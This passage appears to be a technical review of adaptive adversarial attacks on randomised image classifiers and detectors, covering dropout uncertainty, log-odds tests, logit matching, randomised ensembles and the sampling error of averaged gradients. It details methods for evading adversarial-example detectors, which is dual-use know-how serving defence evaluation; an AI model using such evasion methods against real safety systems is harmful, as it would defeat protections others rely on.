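The attack had to change the pictures more to evade the detector. On MNIST, the average ℓ2 change rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to the point where people start to notice. On CIFAR-10, it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but people still could not see the difference. Evading the inner-layer detector on CIFAR-10 had required an increase of only about a third.

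Carlini and Wagner say that 3.68 was the largest distortion needed to evade any of the ten detectors. Their figure for the internal-feature detector on MNIST is slightly higher, at 3.81, but that detector did not work on CIFAR-10 even against attacks that were not designed to evade it. These figures are upper limits on the distortion needed, since a better optimiser might find smaller changes.

They explain the extra distortion by comparing the attack to transfer, in which an attacker makes an adversarial example on one network and uses it against another that she cannot inspect. An attacker who doesn't know the dropout mask is in a similar position, because the network that checks her picture may be one she has never tried. Transferable examples on CIFAR-10 needed about four times the distortion of ordinary ones, close to the fivefold increase for dropout.

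To test whether attacks transfer between networks, they trained two networks on different parts of the MNIST training data and attacked only the first. The pictures fooled the second network 90% of the time, or 98% with an average distortion of 4.23. Full access to the network therefore gave the attacker little advantage. For this reason they called dropout the only one of the ten defences that was "not completely broken", and considered randomisation the most promising direction for further work.

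*Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) later cited the result too favourably. It describes Feinman and colleagues' two scores as the most robust of the ten approaches against white-box attacks, but does not mention that one had failed on CIFAR-10 and that the attack on the other succeeded 98% of the time.

### Why confident mistakes look certain

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, explained why an attack on the label can also lower U(x). They showed that U(x) approximates, up to a constant factor, the mutual information between the label and the network's random weights. This is the part of the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between draws, and it satisfies

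entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + mutual information.

Entropy is never negative, so the mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the average prediction. That entropy falls to zero as the probability of one class approaches 1. An attacker who makes the average prediction confidently wrong therefore also forces the mutual information down, even if she isn't trying to.

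They also found "holes" in the uncertainty of a dropout network, where it confidently labelled meaningless pictures as digits. They did not claim that dropout alone was a convincing defence, but they did report some success in detecting attacks on photographs of cats and dogs. Mutual information had an AUC of 0.73 against one iterative attack. (AUC is the probability that a random adversarial picture scores higher than a random non-adversarial one, so 0.5 is chance.)

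In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) examined the code behind that result and found several errors. For example, the code cropped the noisy comparison pictures wrongly and twice applied the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities. After they corrected the errors, detection was no better than chance.

They also ran their own tests on dropout and three other kinds of Bayesian network. Half of the test pictures were clean and half adversarial, and the detector rejected the most uncertain pictures first. They scored each detector by the classifier's accuracy on the remaining pictures, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. A perfect detector would score 87.5, random rejection would score 50, and a detector that rejected all the clean pictures first would score 12.5. The scores for dropout were as follows.

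| Dataset | One-step attack on the label | PGD on the label | PGD on the label, then on uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 |
| FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) | 75.3 | 31.9 | 28.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.0 | 22.9 | 19.7 |

PGD used 40 steps for each stage and averaged the network's predictions over 10 draws per step. Even without targeting uncertainty, PGD brought the detector's performance well below chance, as expected from Smith and Gal's argument. The detector still worked against the one-step attack, which helps explain why tests with weak attacks had looked encouraging.

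Feng and colleagues conclude that all the methods failed, but one of the other networks did slightly better. It was a small network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples weights much more exactly but needs much more computation. Under the strongest attack, it still scored 60.2 on MNIST and 41.3 on FashionMNIST.

These results look worse for dropout than Carlini and Wagner's, partly because Carlini and Wagner measured how much more the attacker had to distort each picture, while Feng and colleagues set a fixed limit on the distortion. On CIFAR-10 the limit was 8/255 in the ℓ∞ distance, which allows an ℓ2 distortion of up to 1.74 if every colour value (on a scale from 0 to 1) changes by the full amount. Carlini and Wagner needed an average of only 1.1, although they may have changed individual values in some pictures by more than 8/255. Dropout can raise the necessary distortion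 several times over and still give little protection at the usual limit.

### Other measures of disagreement

*LiBRe* (2021) measured how much a network's internal features, as well as its outputs, varied between random draws. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a dropout detector that used the variance of the output probabilities had an AUC of 0.049 against PGD, because the outputs nearly always varied less on adversarial images than on clean ones. Using the variance of internal features raised the AUC to 1.000. The attacks averaged the prediction over 20 draws but tried only to change the label, so this is not evidence that feature variance would detect an attack designed to lower it.

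Attackers have also targeted uncertainty directly. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reports that such attacks could produce a chosen wrong label and avoid detection by dropout. Prior networks, which are trained to express uncertainty explicitly, were harder to attack this way if they had also been trained on adversarial examples.

Dropout gave better results in a speech detector. Jayashankar, Le Roux and Moulin (2020), in *Detecting Audio Attacks on ASR Systems with Dropout Uncertainty*, adapted U(x) to speech recognition with 50 draws per recording. Their attacker optimised a recording so that the system would transcribe it as a command to unlock a phone and delete files, both with and without dropout. A simple threshold on the variance still classified 82.5% of recordings correctly under this attack, compared with 83.3% under an attack that ignored dropout.

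The attack used a dropout rate of 0.05, while the detector used 0.1. Jayashankar and colleagues chose the lower rate because attacks at higher rates rarely produced the command. The higher rate may be a real obstacle to attacks, or their optimiser may just have been too weak. Either way, the detector misjudged more than one recording in six, a high error rate for practical use.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

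Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, developed a sampled attack that can move a Bayesian network's uncertainty up or down. One version minimises the squared distance between the network's expected output μ(x′) and a target G. The gradient is

2 (μ(x′) − G)ᵀ ∇μ(x′),

a product of two quantities that the attacker has to estimate. If she used the same draws for both, their errors would be correlated and the product generally biased. They use two independent sets of draws, which makes the estimate unbiased.

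They tested the attack on a small network trained on MNIST digits, which was normally more uncertain about pictures of letters than about digits. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the attack nearly erased that difference. It raised uncertainty on digits more easily than it lowered uncertainty on letters, but an attacker evading a dropout detector needs low uncertainty. The network did not use dropout, and its task was to recognise pictures as unfamiliar, so the result bears only indirectly on Feinman and colleagues' detector.

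Researchers still propose dropout uncertainty as a warning sign. *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025) found that this uncertainty rose when laser-scanner data contained false points spread uniformly at random. In *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025), it rose from 0.278 to 0.555 as the perturbation budget grew from 0.001 to 0.05. The first test did not optimise against the detector, and the second used standard attacks on the label, so neither shows what would happen if an attacker averaged over dropout masks.

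Some newer detectors avoid repeated draws. *AEGIS* (2026) uses evidential learning, in which a network estimates its uncertainty in a single pass, and cites the amount of computation dropout needs as a reason. If nothing else in such a detector is random, an attacker has no noise to average over and can use an ordinary gradient.

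## Why can averaging over the noise fail?

Taking more samples of the detector's noise brings the attacker's estimate closer to the true gradient of the expected loss. This helps only if the detector rarely flags pictures with a low expected loss, which is not true of some detectors.

Averaging fails for the detector with two settings if its threshold falls from 2 to 0.9. The score is still (x − θ)², where θ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the expected loss is still x² + 1, which is smallest at x = 0. But the score at x = 0 is 1 for both values of θ, so the detector now always flags it. At x = 1 the expected loss is twice as high, but the detector flags x only when θ = −1, which is half the time. No x keeps the score at or below 0.9 for both values of θ, so the attacker cannot evade detection more than half the time. She achieves that rate whenever |x| is between about 0.05 and 1.95.

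Using more draws makes this attack less effective. An attacker who minimises the average score over five fixed draws ends up at ±0.2, ±0.6 or ±1, where the detector flags her half the time. With 10,000 fixed draws, she almost always ends up within 0.05 of zero, where the detector flags her on every check.

The surrogate max(0, s − 0.9) doesn't solve the problem. Its average is 0.1 at x = 0 and 1.55 at x = 1, because it measures how far the score exceeds the threshold, while the detector raises one flag however high the score is. A logistic surrogate does better because it levels off at high scores. If v = 10(s − 0.9), the average of 1/(1 + e^(−v)) is 0.73 at x = 0 and 0.50 at x = 1, so gradient descent moves away from x = 0 unless it starts exactly there.

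Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a better value of the loss always means a stronger attack. They distinguish inconsistent losses from losses that are merely hard to optimise. With an inconsistent loss, an attack can fail even if its optimiser finds the best possible value.

### A detector that measures lost confidence

The log-odds detector of Roth and colleagues is the best-documented case. Let z(x) be the classifier's logits for a picture x, y the class it predicts, i any other class, and η the detector's noise. The detector computes

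g_i(x) = E( z_i(x + η) − z_y(x + η) ) + ( z_y(x) − z_i(x) ),

rescales it using its mean and spread on clean pictures, and flags x if the result is above a threshold for any class i. In words, g_i is the lead of class y over class i without noise, minus its average lead with noise. If "frog" leads "ship" by 12 logits without noise and by 3 with it, g is 9.

The idea that noise partly undoes an adversarial change depends on the network being nonlinear. In a linear classifier, noise with a mean of zero leaves the average lead unchanged, so g is zero for every picture.

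On a wide ResNet, a common type of image classifier, the detector caught 99.1% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images made with ordinary PGD and flagged 0.2% of clean ones. Another test used an attacker who knew about the defence and, at each step, averaged the classification loss over K = 100 noisy copies of the image, with the same kind of noise as the detector. The detector still caught 71.4% of this attacker's images, with a false positive rate of 4.5%. On two smaller networks, it caught 75.5% and 81.3%.

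They chose this attack because it had defeated the dropout detector, and they described it as the optimal strategy against randomised defences. But it worked against dropout because confidence in the wrong label also lowers the dropout score. Confidence doesn't lower g in the same way, because logits can keep growing after the probabilities have settled near 0 and 1.

Tramèr and colleagues explained the failure by splitting g into two parts:

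s₁ = E( z_i(x + η) − z_y(x + η) ) and s₂ = z_y(x) − z_i(x).

A large s₁ means the label is sensitive to noise, and a large s₂ means the classifier is very confident without noise. The attacker has to keep their sum small. The table gives made-up numbers for a detector with a threshold of 3, where i is "ship" and the classifier predicts "frog" for every picture.

| Picture | Lead without noise (s₂) | Average lead with noise (−s₁) | g |
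|---|---|---|---|
| Clean frog | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Altered ship, smallest change that works | 1 | −5 | 6 |
| Altered ship, PGD | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Altered ship, PGD averaged over noise | 32 | 24 | 8 |
| Altered ship, logits matched to a clean frog | 10 | 9 | 1 |

An attack that looks for the smallest change leaves the picture just past the decision boundary (the surface where the label changes), so noise easily pushes it back. PGD keeps increasing the classifier's confidence for as long as it runs, and s₂ becomes abnormally large. Averaging over noise strengthens the label on noisy copies, which lowers s₁, but it doesn't limit s₂, so the detector could catch even an attacker who computed the average exactly.

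Measurements by Roth and colleagues fit this explanation. Adversarial pictures were on average 0.37 from the nearest decision boundary in ℓ2 distance, compared with 0.27 for clean pictures. They used this result to rule out the idea that adversarial pictures are detectable because they are too close to a boundary. The result also suggests that PGD pushed its pictures further past the boundary than necessary.

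### Matching a clean picture

The attacker needs a picture that is about as confident, and about as stable under noise, as a clean one. Tramèr and colleagues therefore dropped the classification loss. For an altered ship that should pass as a frog, they took a clean photograph x_t of a frog and used PGD to minimise

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²,

the squared distance between the two pictures' logits. This keeps s₂ at a normal level and also secures the wrong label, since the largest logit will be the one for "frog".

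They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Every altered picture fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of them, although the attack had not used any noise. A version of the detector that combines ten noise sources caught 10%. It runs more tests on each picture, so each test has to be less strict to keep the overall false positive rate the same. When they added EOT, averaging the logit-matching objective over noisy copies, detection fell to 0%. (The paper's main text calls the 17% and 0% "accuracy", but the appendix, which describes the experiment in full, gives them as detection rates.)

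A suitable objective with no draws did much better than the classification loss with 100 draws per step. The two attacks came from different teams and may have differed in other ways, such as the number of steps, but this is unlikely to explain a gap between 71.4% and 17%. Averaging still helped by removing the last 17%.

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently found a very similar attack. Their "logit mimicry" matches the average logits of a class instead of those of one photograph. They compute one average for clean pictures of the target class and another for noisy copies of those pictures. The attack then minimises

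0.25 ‖z(x′) − h‖ + 0.75 ‖z(x′ + η) − h′‖,

where h is the clean average and h′ the noisy one.

They compared mimicry with a classification loss that gave a weight of 0.25 to the picture itself and 0.75 to an average over 10 noisy copies. Both attacks used 50 steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255. The table shows the share of adversarial pictures that the log-odds test caught at a false positive rate of 5%, for four strengths of noise on a pixel scale from −1 to 1.

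| Noise strength | Classification loss, no noise | Classification loss, 10 noisy copies | Logit mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55.4% | 51.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 98.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 88.2% | 0.0% |

Averaging helped the attack at every noise strength, but never enough to bring the detection rate down to the false positive rate. The two rates were closer at a stricter threshold. With noise of 0.1 and a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught only 3.6% of the averaged attack's pictures.

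The comparison probably understates how well averaging can work. Hosseini and colleagues used a classification loss that keeps falling until the target class leads every other class by 50 logits, which creates the excess confidence that the detector tests for. A smaller margin might have lowered the detection rate, although one that was too small would leave the label sensitive to noise.

They also replaced the hand-designed test with a small neural network trained on the logits of a picture and the average logits of its noisy copies. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught between 81.6% and 99.6% of the averaged attack's pictures, but no more than 1.6% of the mimicry pictures. After they retrained it on mimicry pictures, it caught 62.7% of them, but an attack aimed directly at the new detector reduced this to 1.7%. Repeating the cycle of attack and retraining produced a detector that caught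 2.9%.

Matching the features of clean pictures can weaken a randomised detector even when the attacker ignores its noise. Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, altered pictures in batches so that their features in every layer of the network had nearly the same distribution as those of clean pictures. To catch 95% of these altered pictures, the log-odds detector had to flag 88% of clean ones, compared with 56% when the attack was PGD. Random guessing would flag 95% of clean pictures, so the detector did only slightly better than chance against the matching attack.

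Logit matching may not work on every classifier. Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, makes it hard to give one picture the logits of another. Tramèr and colleagues thought their attack would probably fail if the log-odds detector protected such a network, and left open whether a better attack exists.

### Two requirements that pull in opposite directions

In 2019 Hu and colleagues proposed a detector that checks for both faults. It adds Gaussian noise to the picture and flags it if the class probabilities change by more than a set amount. It also runs an adversarial attack on the picture and flags it if changing the label takes more than a set number of steps. A picture just past a decision boundary fails the noise check, and a picture far past the boundary fails the step check. Earlier work had broken a detector that used only the noise check.

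Hu and colleagues tested their detector with a loss that had four terms:

L = λL₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄.

The loss term L₁ is for making the classifier give the wrong label, and L₂ is the average change in the class probabilities under noise. L₃ and L₄ are for keeping the input close to a decision boundary, and depend on how the classifier responds after one gradient step towards another class. The attack averaged L₂ over the noise and used BPDA for L₃ and L₄, which are not differentiable, but it did not defeat the detector.

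Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any optimiser could lower all four terms together. Because only one weight, λ, was adjustable, they suspected that L₁ dominated and the other terms barely affected the result. L₁ is a cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of a class probability, and it has the same problem of scale as the dropout score. Its gradient can have a length of about 1 near a decision boundary and 0.00001 or less where the classifier is confident.

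They also found that Hu and colleagues' PGD code did not take the sign of the gradient, so it took tiny steps wherever the gradient was tiny. At a budget of 0.1, this version succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with a loss based on logits, although the two losses normally give results within a few percentage points of each other. Since the optimiser was also faulty, we can't blame the four-term loss alone for the failure.

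Their own attack did not combine the requirements into a loss. They ran 100 steps of ordinary PGD to get a confidently misclassified picture x′, then looked for a suitable picture on the straight line between x′ and the original x:

x_α = αx′ + (1 − α)x, with α between 0 and 1.

Images near x′ keep their label under noise but are too far from the boundary, while those closer to x are near the boundary but change label when noise is added. There is often an image in between that passes both checks.

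The attackers first tried 1,000 values of α for each picture. This took several minutes per picture because the detector runs its own attack at every check. It also sometimes missed solutions where α was below 0.0001. They then switched to binary search. If a picture passes the noise check but is too far from the boundary, the search moves towards x. If it is near the boundary but fails the noise check, the search moves towards x′. If it fails both, the attacker starts again with a new x′. Fourteen halvings locate α to within 0.0001. The search reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the pictures.

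The search works because it reduces a problem with thousands of variables to one variable, and the attacker can tell from each failed check which way to move it. She also uses the detector's real verdict, so she doesn't need a surrogate that might be inconsistent or a gradient that might be wrong.

Most of the loss was unnecessary for attacking another defence. The defence was a classifier that generated 10 random internal codes per class, computed four terms for each code and combined them into a score for the class. It rejected pictures whose class probabilities looked unusual. Its designers had attacked all the components together and failed, even with large budgets. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that only one of the four terms had much influence on the class scores. They optimised that term alone and matched the class scores to those of clean pictures, which reduced accuracy to 1% on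 CIFAR-10.

If a loss needs several terms, their weights can determine the outcome. Kaya and colleagues combined a classification loss with a penalty for differing from clean pictures, and varied the penalty's weight, γ. They tested the resulting pictures on a detector that judges them in groups of 300. With γ = 1, the classifier mislabelled all the pictures and the detector flagged 20% of the groups. With γ = 32, the classifier mislabelled 97% of the pictures and the detector flagged 6% of the groups. With γ = 128, the detector flagged only 0.3% of the groups, but the share of mislabelled pictures fell to 58%. An evaluator who tried only one of these weights could have reached a very different conclusion about the detector depending on which one they chose.

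### An exact average that still misleads

In the cases so far, the attackers estimated their averages from samples. A randomised ensemble picks one of a few classifiers at random for each input, so an attacker can compute the expected loss exactly by averaging the classifiers' losses, weighted by their probabilities. If an attack using this exact average fails, sampling error can't be the cause.

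*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proposed an ensemble of two classifiers, an adversarially trained network and a second classifier trained on adversarial examples made for the first. Under the usual attack, the pair seemed much more robust than a single network. Dbouk and Shanbhag, in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), showed that this apparent robustness came from a flaw in the attack.

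Suppose an ensemble picks one of two linear classifiers at random, each with probability one half, and an attacker can change a clean input by δ = (δ₁, δ₂), with a length of at most 1.2. The first classifier gets the input wrong if δ₁ is above 1, and the second if δ₂ is above 1. With δ = (1.2, 0), the attacker fools the first classifier, and so fools the ensemble half the time. She cannot fool both classifiers, since that would take a length of more than 1.41.

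An attacker who averages the cross-entropy loss minimises the mean of log(1 + e^(1 − δ₁)) and log(1 + e^(1 − δ₂)). The minimum is at δ = (0.85, 0.85), where the mean loss is 0.77, compared with 0.96 at (1.2, 0). But both components are below 1, so she fools neither classifier. Averaging the logits instead, as *Randomization matters* recommends, leads to the same point.

Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that this can happen with linear ensembles in general. Each step of PGD on the averaged loss is the same as a step against a single "auxiliary" classifier, whose weights mix the members' weights and which may not belong to the ensemble. PGD on the averaged loss is therefore not "consistent", which Dbouk and Shanbhag define as always finding a change that lowers the ensemble's expected accuracy when one exists within the budget and every member classifies the clean input correctly.

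Their alternative, ARC, goes through the ensemble's members one at a time, starting with the one used most often. For each one, it finds the direction that fools that member with the smallest change, adds enough of it to the current δ, and rescales the result to fit the budget. It keeps the new δ only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise. ARC is provably consistent for linear classifiers. For neural networks, it treats each member as roughly linear around the current picture.

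On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and a small network called ResNet-20, the ensemble had an accuracy of 61.1% under PGD on the averaged loss, but only 40.7% under ARC. A single adversarially trained network had 45.7% under ordinary PGD. Randomness therefore seemed to add about 15 percentage points of accuracy when the ensemble was attacked with PGD, but ARC showed that the ensemble was 5 points worse than the single network. The same reversal occurred with all five network designs tested.

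They also ran the averaged attack from one random start, and then from ten. Keeping the start with the best expected loss out of ten should work at least as well as using a single start. Instead the ensemble's accuracy rose slightly, from 62.80% to 62.95%, and from 69.28% to 70.14% under an ℓ2 budget. These differences are small, but they are in the direction an inconsistent loss would produce.

These ensembles are classifiers, but the same problem arises when attacking a detector that picks one of several tests at random, as MagNet does with its autoencoders. If no picture within the budget passes every test, the attacker may do best by passing some tests and ignoring the rest, but minimising the average loss pushes her to compromise between them.

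*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) shows that finding the best attack is NP-hard even for mixtures of linear classifiers, so no known efficient method always finds it. An attacker who faces only two or three linear members can check every combination, but this soon becomes impractical with more members. In *Lattice Climber Attack*, Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025) derived two desirable properties of an attack from the geometry of the problem and showed that existing attacks on mixtures do not have both. Even ARC's figures may therefore overstate how robust these ensembles are.

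### How to check a loss

An evaluator can start by asking what inputs a perfect optimiser of the loss would find. Tramèr and colleagues found a flaw this way in the tests of a detector that had no randomness. Its ten networks each scored how well a picture fitted one class, and the detector rejected a picture if the score for the predicted class was too low. The designers' attack raised the highest score among all the wrong classes, so it could be raising the score for "truck" while the classifier was predicting "frog". Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one target class at a time, got the classifier to predict it by a small margin, and then raised only the score for that class. At a false positive rate of 5%, this cut accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%.

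To check whether the loss matches the detector's behaviour, an evaluator can also rank the finished pictures from many runs by loss and count how often the detector flags each one on new draws of its noise. If the pictures with the best losses are not the ones that pass most often, a better optimiser or more draws will not fix the attack.

The evaluator can also measure everything the detector measures, on both adversarial and clean images. A value that is either too low or too high can reveal an attack. The detection rate alone would not have shown that the classifier was more confident on PGD's images than on clean ones, or that images from attacks that seek the smallest change were less stable under noise.

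An attacker can minimise the detector's own score. For a detector that averages many draws, this loss is close to consistent, since the detector flags a picture exactly when the score is too high, but it can be hard to optimise. Roth and colleagues found that backpropagating through their test worked less well than averaging the classification loss, and Carlini and Wagner had a similar experience with the dropout score. Logit matching avoids both inconsistency and this difficulty in optimisation. The squared distance is smooth, and if it reaches zero with and without noise, the altered picture gets the same score as a clean picture that passes. However, it requires more than the attacker strictly needs, so it may use up some of her budget unnecessarily.

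### Detectors and defences from 2026

Designers still publish detectors that compare a picture with noisy copies of itself. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) does this for medical scans, and argues that the method resists adaptive attacks to the extent that noise-resistant adversarial examples are hard to make, but EOT routinely makes them. This detector compares output probabilities, which barely change once the classifier is very confident, so the excess confidence that exposed attacks to the log-odds detector would help attackers here. Averaging the classification loss alone over the noise may well be enough to evade it.

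In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested their detector against an attack that raised the cross-entropy loss on the correct label while lowering the detector's score. The score combines two statistics for a batch of pictures, the spread of their features and the variation in each picture's features under Gaussian noise. At a budget of 4/255, the detector still flagged 81.8% of batches of 10 adversarial pictures and 99.8% of batches of 20. An attack on the spread statistic alone reduced detection from 100% to 18.6% for batches of 10.

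Zhou and colleagues suggest that it is harder to reduce a picture's sensitivity to noise while keeping the wrong label. Another possible explanation is that the cross-entropy loss keeps rewarding the attacker for confidence after the label has changed, which may work against the term meant to make her pictures look normal. A stronger test would stop rewarding confidence beyond a small margin and try several weights, as Kaya and colleagues did.

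Averaging can also be the wrong choice when the attacker can cancel the randomness instead. *Random Logit Scaling* protects a classifier by multiplying all its logits by a random factor at each query. It reports that the defence still lowered an attacker's success rate by at least about 45% when she averaged the returned scores. But the factor cancels out of ratios of logit gaps, such as the lead of "ship" over "frog" divided by the lead of "ship" over "truck". An attacker whose loss used only such ratios would have no randomness to average, so the test may overstate the protection.

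*Learning to Verify* (2026) tests each detector in its comparison with a separate attack optimised against that detector's own anomaly score. It tests the proposed detector with and without the "signature" component that the method is named for. The version without it had the higher AUC under these attacks.

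## How does sampling error shrink as draws are added?

An attacker with a suitable loss still has to estimate the loss's gradient from a finite number of draws. The error of an average falls only with the square root of the number of draws, so an accurate estimate takes many of them. But an attack can succeed with poor estimates, because errors from different steps partly cancel.

### The error of an average

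If the loss on a single draw has standard deviation σ, the average loss over m independent draws has variance σ²/m. *Mini-batch Stochastic Approximation Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Composite Optimization* (Ghadimi, Lan and Zhang, 2013) proves the same for gradients by expanding the squared length of the summed errors. Products of errors from different draws average to zero, which leaves only the squared error of each draw, at most σ² on average. These add up to at most mσ², and dividing by m² gives the bound σ²/m.

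The typical error is therefore σ/√m, so halving it takes four times as many draws. The altered ship that scores 0 on nine draws in ten and 5 on the tenth has a mean score of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. An average over 100 draws is typically off by 0.15, and one over 400 draws by 0.075.

Hoeffding's inequality turns this into a guarantee. For a loss between 0 and 1,

Pr( |empirical mean − L(x′)| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2mt²).

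To be within 0.05 of the true value with 95% confidence, the attacker needs m = ln(40)/0.005, or about 738 draws. Raising the confidence to 99% takes only 1,060 draws, but halving the error to 0.025 at 95% confidence takes 2,952. If the loss has a range of b instead of 1, these numbers grow by a factor of b².

The inequality holds for every distribution on the interval, so it often overstates how many draws are needed. By the normal approximation, about 385 draws are enough even in the worst case, when the loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and about 16 are enough if the standard deviation is 0.1.

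These figures apply to one picture chosen before the draws. To cover 1,000 such pictures at once, the attacker can divide the 5% chance of error equally among them, which raises the number of draws required by Hoeffding's bound from 738 to 2,120. None of these figures apply to a picture she has optimised on the same draws, because that picture depends on the draws.

### Why steps with many wrong signs still help

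Under an ℓ∞ budget, PGD uses only the sign of each averaged derivative. Suppose the derivative for one colour value has a mean one tenth of its standard deviation. By the normal approximation, the average of m draws has the wrong sign with probability Φ(−0.1√m), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. This probability is 46% for one draw, 16% for 100, and 5% for about 271.

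An analysis in *signSGD* (2018), a paper on training networks with sign-based steps, shows why such steps can still be useful. Let gᵢ be the true derivative for colour value i, pᵢ the chance of getting its sign wrong, and βᵢ a limit on the curvature in that direction. A step of size α lowers the loss, on average, by at least

α Σ |gᵢ| (1 − 2pᵢ) − (α²/2) Σ βᵢ.

If every pᵢ is below one half, the first sum is positive, and a small enough α makes it outweigh the second. If each of the 3,072 signs for a CIFAR-10 picture is wrong 46% of the time, one draw moves about 1,658 colour values the right way and 1,414 the wrong way.

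The formula also shows the effect of extra draws. If all colour values have the same ratio of mean to standard deviation, the best step size is proportional to 1 − 2p, and the guaranteed decrease with that step size is proportional to (1 − 2p)². The table uses a ratio of one tenth.

| Draws per step | Wrong signs | Decrease per step, relative to exact gradient | Decrease per gradient computation, relative to one draw |
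|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 0.6% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 38% | 6.2% | 0.97 |
| 100 | 16% | 47% | 0.73 |
| 271 | 5% | 81% | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 0.16 |

Averaging ten draws makes a step almost ten times as good but takes ten times the computation, so the attacker makes about the same progress for the same computation. Beyond a few hundred draws, most of the signs are right and more averaging is largely wasted. With one draw per step, the attacker needs steps about 8.6 times smaller than with 100 draws, and many more of them.

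*Enhancing SignSGD* (2026) proves a similar result. The progress it guarantees is proportional to the derivative where the derivative is large compared with the noise, and to the derivative's square where the noise dominates. With a fixed number of draws per step, however, its bound on the remaining gradient levels off at an amount proportional to σ/√m.

*signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (2018) gives a convergence guarantee for a single draw per step, assuming the noise is symmetric with a single peak. *Better Convergence Guarantees for Sign-Based Momentum Methods* (2025) points out that many kinds of noise do not have this shape, and it cites earlier work that found that sign steps with a fixed number of draws may not converge even on convex problems.

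For example, suppose a derivative is −1 on nine draws in ten and 19 on the tenth. Its mean is 1, but a single draw gives the wrong sign 90% of the time, so small steps would steadily move the colour value the wrong way. Averaging ten draws before taking the sign gives the right sign 65% of the time. A detector that reacts strongly to an altered picture on a few draws and hardly at all on the rest could produce gradients like this. The original *signSGD* analysis avoids the symmetry assumption by using K draws in each of K steps, which takes K² gradient computations.

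Averaging more draws also brings the estimated gradient closer to the true gradient's direction. If every derivative has a standard deviation ten times its mean, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients with m draws is about 1/√(1 + 100/m), which is 0.10 for one draw, 0.71 for 100 and 0.95 for 1,000. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, measured the angle between the attacker's change to the picture and the gradient of the random network that then classified it. As the attack used more draws, the cosine rose and accuracy fell. The cosine stayed below 1 even with many draws, because the attacker cannot know which draws the classifier will make.

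They also varied the classifier's own draws. A dropout network's accuracy under attack was 47.2% with one draw per prediction and 47.0% with 100. Their explanation is that averaging brings the classifier's gradient closer in direction to the attacker's change but also shortens it, and the two effects cancel on average. In one of the six networks, however, accuracy rose from 44.7% to 48.0%.

### More draws per step, or more steps?

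The theory of stochastic gradient descent describes this trade-off more generally, for ordinary gradient steps. As is usual in optimisation, ε in this part is the gradient length the attacker wants to reach, not the perturbation budget.

Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, studied losses that need not be convex. They assume that the gradient estimate is unbiased, that its squared error averages at most σ², and that the true gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. Let Δ be the difference between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. After k steps of a suitable fixed size, they pick one of the points visited at random. The squared length of the gradient there is, on average, at most

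2βΔ/k + 2σ√(2βΔ/k).

Averaging m draws at each step replaces σ with σ/√m, which gives

2βΔ/k + 2σ√(2βΔ/(km)).

The noise term depends only on km, the total number of draws. Using fewer, larger batches for the same total leaves the noise term unchanged but increases the first term.

The noise term falls to ε²/2 when km is 32βΔσ²/ε⁴. The total number of draws is therefore of order σ²/ε⁴, and halving the target gradient length ε takes 16 times as many draws. (Ghadimi and Lan write σ²/ε² because their ε limits the squared length.) It takes roughly σ²/ε² draws to tell a gradient of length ε from noise. A step with such a gradient lowers the loss by order ε², so the number of steps is of order 1/ε². Multiplying the draws per step by the number of steps gives the total.

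If σ = 1, 2βΔ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the attacker needs 160,000 draws. The bound on the squared length is 0.0050 with one draw per step and 0.0056 with 100 draws in each of 1,600 steps. It rises to 0.0100, which just meets the target, with 800 draws in each of 200 steps, and to 0.055 with 8,000 draws in each of 20 steps. The attacker can therefore choose any batch size up to about 800 and still meet the target, provided she uses smaller steps for smaller batches.

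An attacker must also bring the perturbation back within budget after each step, which this theorem does not cover. Ghadimi and colleagues extended the theorem to such projected steps, but with one draw per step their bound is at least σ² for any step size. They therefore recommended a batch size that grows with the square root of the total number of draws. In the example, this gives about 460 steps of about 350 draws each.

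Later proofs removed the earlier proof's requirement for large batches. *Stochastic subgradient method converges at the rate O(k^(−1/4)) on weakly convex functions* (2018) proves convergence for projected steps without batches, and *Stochastic model-based minimization of weakly convex functions* (2018) obtains a total of order ε⁻⁴ for a wider family of methods. Every function that meets Ghadimi and Lan's smoothness condition is weakly convex, meaning that adding a large enough quadratic makes it convex. The attack itself therefore seems not to need large batches.

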